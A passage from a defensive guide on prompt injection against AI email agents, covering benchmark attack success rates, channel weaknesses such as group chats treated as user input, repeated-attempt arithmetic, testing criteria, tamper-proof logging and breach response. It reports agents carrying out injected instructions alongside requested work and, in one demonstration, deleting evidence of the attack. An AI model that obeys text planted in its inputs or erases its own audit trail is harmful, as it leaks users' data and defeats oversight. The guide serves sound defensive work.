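| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer answers that ignore injections | 96% |
| Protect AI, Prompt Guard and Model Armor | Classify text as safe or hostile | Over 90% each |
| PIGuard | Classifies text as safe or hostile | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its tool calls | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

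On AgentDojo's fixed attacks, the attack success rate had been as low as 1% with Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching, and 2% with Meta SecAlign. The increase is too large to be explained by an unlucky choice of test cases. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors collectively succeeded every time. Testing by a skilled person is therefore still needed even when an automated tool finds no successful attacks.

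These percentages come from tests in which the attackers could try many versions and had plenty of computing power, and the search received each detector's confidence score. They don't mean that 95 of every 100 hostile emails would work. Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, and didn't measure how much that would cost a criminal. They still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

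CaMeL's fixed plans prevent untrusted text from determining the agent's actions, but none of the 12 defences does this. The results are strong evidence against relying on a model or filter to recognise attacks, but they aren't evidence that a ban enforced by ordinary code will fail. Testers should look for actions that such a ban doesn't cover, or for false data that would get past it.

### Tests from 2026

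Zhao and colleagues ran 169 attacks on OpenClaw with each of five models. Fifty of the attacks arrived by email, combining ten styles of injection with five goals. These email attacks succeeded 20% of the time with GPT-5.3-Codex, 12% with Gemini 3.1 Pro, 6% each with Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5, and 2% with Claude Opus 4.6. The 2% is one success in 50, which is compatible with a true rate of around 10%.

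All 15 attacks sent through group chats succeeded against every model. OpenClaw labelled emails as tool results, but it labelled messages from anyone in the group as coming from the user. The same models did far worse than with email because of this choice in the software around them. If Mara's firm connects a chat program to an agent it has tested only with email, the earlier results won't show how well the agent resists attacks sent through chat.

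A filter and a rule checker then stopped every attack with GPT-5.3-Codex, and interrupted only nine of 899 tool calls in harmless tasks. Zhao and colleagues wrote seven of the rules for the harms in their own test, so they do not claim general protection.

Adaptive attacks on email succeeded much more often. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), one such attack succeeded in 69.8% of email cases, averaged over models and goals, compared with 59.3% on GitHub and 55.0% on Slack. For stealing data by email, the rate was 79.4%. The models and tasks differ from those in LivePI, so we can't attribute the whole gap to adaptation, but Mara shouldn't treat 2% to 20% as an upper limit.

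INFUSE, from October 2026, tests agents on longer command-line jobs, such as fixing software and organising files. It combines 40 tasks with 56 attack scenarios and 19 models, for 41,824 attack runs. Without added defences, attacks succeeded in 19.6% of runs according to the model judge and 15.4% according to checks for physical evidence, such as a stolen file. Email is only one of the places where an attacker's text might appear, so these rates are a poor guide to the risk in an accounts mailbox.

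GPT-5 completed the user's task in 94.3% of attacked runs, but the attacks succeeded in 26.3%. Nguyen and colleagues found that it often treated the injected instruction as a necessary step and carried it out alongside the requested work, so a completed task doesn't show that the agent did nothing else. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest attack success rate, at 3.2%, but only because a spending limit cut many of its runs short. Mara's tester should check that each run finished before counting it as a successful defence.

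Attacks succeeded 58.2% of the time on a harder subset used to test defences. Explicit instructions to ignore injections cut the success rate to 14.3%. Two safety classifiers designed for chat only reduced it from 58.2% to about 44%, and rewording the incoming text made two of the models easier to attack. The 14.3% is encouraging for such a simple measure, but the attackers hadn't adapted to the instructions.

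Nguyen and colleagues took 456 attacks that had succeeded elsewhere and replayed them against two commercial coding agents that used the same models. Only 22.4% still worked. A test score therefore applies only to the complete system that was tested, and a supplier that quotes only the model's score hasn't tested Mara's extension.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A stranger can send more than one email. If each has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance that at least one of $n$ succeeds is

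$$P = 1-(1-p)^n$$

Here $(1-p)^n$ is the chance that all of them fail.

| Success rate per attempt | Within 10 attempts | Within 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.625% | 6.1% | 47% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 2.5% | 22% | 92% |

The second row is the 3/n limit for a defence that stopped all 480 independent attacks. EmailStateGuard's 480 trials used only 120 different emails, so the last row is the fairer limit for it.

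Real attempts aren't independent, and this can help either side. Suppose one in ten email designs works 10% of the time and the rest never work. The average success rate is 1%. An attacker who picks a design at random and sends it 100 times has only about a 10% chance, because he has probably picked a useless one. In general, if $p$ varies between designs and the attacker keeps reusing one of them,

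$$\mathbb{E}\left[1-(1-p)^n\right] \le 1-\left(1-\mathbb{E}[p]\right)^n$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over designs. The simple formula then overestimates the danger. Claude Opus 4.6's single-attempt rate of 17.8% on Anthropic's computer-use test would imply near-certain success within 200 independent attempts, but the measured rate was 78.6%.

An attacker who learns which designs work does better than the formula predicts. If his chance per email rises from 1% to 10%, ten emails give him a 65% chance of at least one success. He can find a working design without emailing the target, by practising on his own copy of the product or using an attack that somebody else found.

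In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, 0.5% of attack attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, but participants eventually found a successful attack for 13 of the 37 scenarios. Those attacks worked on other models 44% to 81% of the time. One template, with small changes, worked in 21 of 41 scenarios and on nine models. Mara's firm could therefore be the first target to which an attacker sends an email that already works.

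By the same formula, keeping the chance of a breach below 5% over 100 independent attempts requires $p$ to be below about 0.051%. Demonstrating that at 95% confidence would take about 5,850 different attacks with no successes, and the result would apply only to attacks like those in the test. An accounts office can't rely on a measured attack success rate to rule out its worst losses, so it needs controls that make those losses impossible even when the model fails.

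### Acceptance criteria for Mara's firm

The developer can test those controls without writing a clever injection. He replaces the reading model with a small script that produces the worst output the format allows, such as a false amount or the wrong category. He then replaces the acting agent with a script that requests every forbidden action. Whatever the controls let through is what an attacker could do after completely fooling the model. This test is cheap and gives the same result every time, so the firm should run it before paying for a skilled tester.

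The firm should agree on its limits before testing, so that nobody adjusts them to fit the results. The numbers below are one reasonable choice for an office of this size.

| Result in testing | Decision |
|---|---|
| Private data reaches an unapproved address or server | Blocks launch, even if it happens once |
| The system pays, deletes permanently, creates a forwarding rule or changes bank details without the required approval | Blocks launch, even if it happens once |
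| A stranger's instruction survives into a later session | Blocks launch, even if it happens once |
| Nobody can trace an action to a request and a message | Blocks launch, even if it happens once |
| An attack falsifies the summary or hides a message | Allowed in at most 2 of 100 different attacks, if Mara can still see the full inbox |
| An attack puts something wrong in a draft | Allowed in at most 5 of 100, if Mara reviews every draft |
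| Harmless tasks completed | At least 90% of the number completed without the defences |
| Genuine messages held for review | No more than 20 a day |

After a launch-blocking failure, the developer should remove the permission or add a rule in code, then rerun the whole test. Adding the successful email to a filter isn't enough, because the next tester will reword it. The limits on less serious failures are looser because no current method keeps every summary accurate, and a mistaken summary reaches Mara before it can cause a money transfer.

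Any of these changes should trigger a re-test:

- a new model, including an update the supplier makes without changing the product's name
- a new tool, connector or permission
- a new version of the extension or the acting agent, or a change to its system prompt
- a new category in the record that passes between the two programs
- a published attack on any product the system uses

The firm can rerun the scripted tests after every change and save the human testers for larger ones. It should also ask suppliers to announce model updates in advance. If a supplier won't, a monthly test limits how long a change can go unnoticed.

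### Keeping a log that leads back to the message

If a statement leaks, Mara needs to know which email caused it. Her mail server's log will show what left the firm, but not why. The software should therefore give each task an identifier and attach it to every step. An entry for the stranger's invoice might look like this:

```
task:          2026-10-14-0093
request:       "Summarise today's mail and draft replies to
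               suppliers who ask whether we have paid them."
message:       1482, with the fingerprint of the original
removed text:  214 hidden characters, copy kept
versions:      reading model, system prompt, rules
record:        invoice, 640.00, due 2026-10-30
proposed:      add to the queue of bills
rule check:    held, supplier not on file
approval:      Mara, rejected at 09:42
sent out:      nothing
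```

The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the message, and an investigator can use it to confirm that nobody has altered the stored copy. If an action goes ahead, the log should also record the exact tool call, the credential it used, the final address of any web request, and every message the agent had read in that session.

Ordinary software should write the log to a place the agent can't edit. LayerX's demonstration against Claude in Chrome ended with the agent deleting the evidence. The log will contain private mail, so the firm should restrict who can read it and decide how long to keep it. It will also contain the attacker's words, which could mislead an AI assistant helping with the investigation, so any model that reads Mara's log should have no tools. Nguyen and colleagues cite research on injections that reach agents through cloud logs.

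Nobody will read thousands of entries a day, so the software should raise an alert for a few unusual events. Outgoing traffic is a good thing to monitor. In *Silent Egress* (2026), an agent contacted the attacker's server in almost 90% of attacked runs and in none of 120 harmless ones. Real monitoring is harder, because the harmless pages in that test gave the agent no reason to contact the server, while an agent in real use may contact many new sites for good reasons. Mara's agent should contact very few addresses, so a new one should trigger an immediate alert. Repeated refusals by the rule checker and large amounts of hidden text in an email should also trigger one.

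### Responding to a breach

Suppose a customer calls to ask why Mara sent him a strange attachment. She can't yet tell whether the agent sent it or someone stole her password. She should treat the agent as compromised and take these steps in order.

1. **Stop the agent.** Someone switches off both programs, including any scheduled tasks, and freezes the queue of outgoing mail. Nobody should delete the suspicious email or reinstall the software, because the investigation needs them. The firm should practise this step in advance and make sure that more than one person can do it.

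2. **Revoke its tokens.** A token is a credential that lets a program into an account without the password. Changing Mara's password may leave it valid, so an administrator has to cancel it in the mail service and in every other connected service. If the agent ran in her browser, she should also end all her logged-in sessions. The administrator then looks for forwarding rules, shared files and newly authorised programs, which could give the attacker another way in.

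3. **Find the same message in other mailboxes.** An attacker who wrote to Mara may have written to her colleagues. The administrator searches for the sender, the subject, the links and any hidden text in the log, because the attacker may have varied the visible wording. He quarantines the copies and checks whether an assistant has already processed any of them. If other agents in the firm can read those mailboxes, they stay off until he finishes.

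4. **Trace what left the firm.** The evidence should come from the mail server, the network and the connected services. Nobody should ask the agent what it did, since it may repeat the attacker's story. If the agent made an unexplained web request, the firm should assume that anything in its context window at the time may have leaked. For an agent on a supplier's servers, Mara has to request the supplier's logs quickly, before they expire.

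5. **Clear stored memory.** The developer saves a copy as evidence, then deletes the assistant's notes, cached summaries and unfinished tasks from the time the hostile message arrived. He also checks drafts, contacts and supplier records for changes. If he can't date an entry, he should delete it, because a single surviving instruction could restart the attack.

6. **Notify the people affected.** They may include customers, suppliers, the insurer and the makers of the software. UK law gives a firm 72 hours from becoming aware of a personal data breach to tell the data protection regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. The notice can go out before the investigation ends, with more details to follow.

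Some calls should be made before the last step. If money may have moved, Mara should ring the bank on a number she already has as soon as somebody has stopped the agent. If the agent has sent hostile messages to other firms, warning those firms early may stop their assistants from processing the messages.

Before switching the agent back on, the developer replays the attack on the test copy with the old settings to confirm the cause. He then applies the fix, replays the attack with several variations, and adds them to the permanent test set. The agent gets new credentials and restarts with permission only to save drafts. If he can't reproduce the attack or explain it from the log, the permissions that made the breach possible should stay off.
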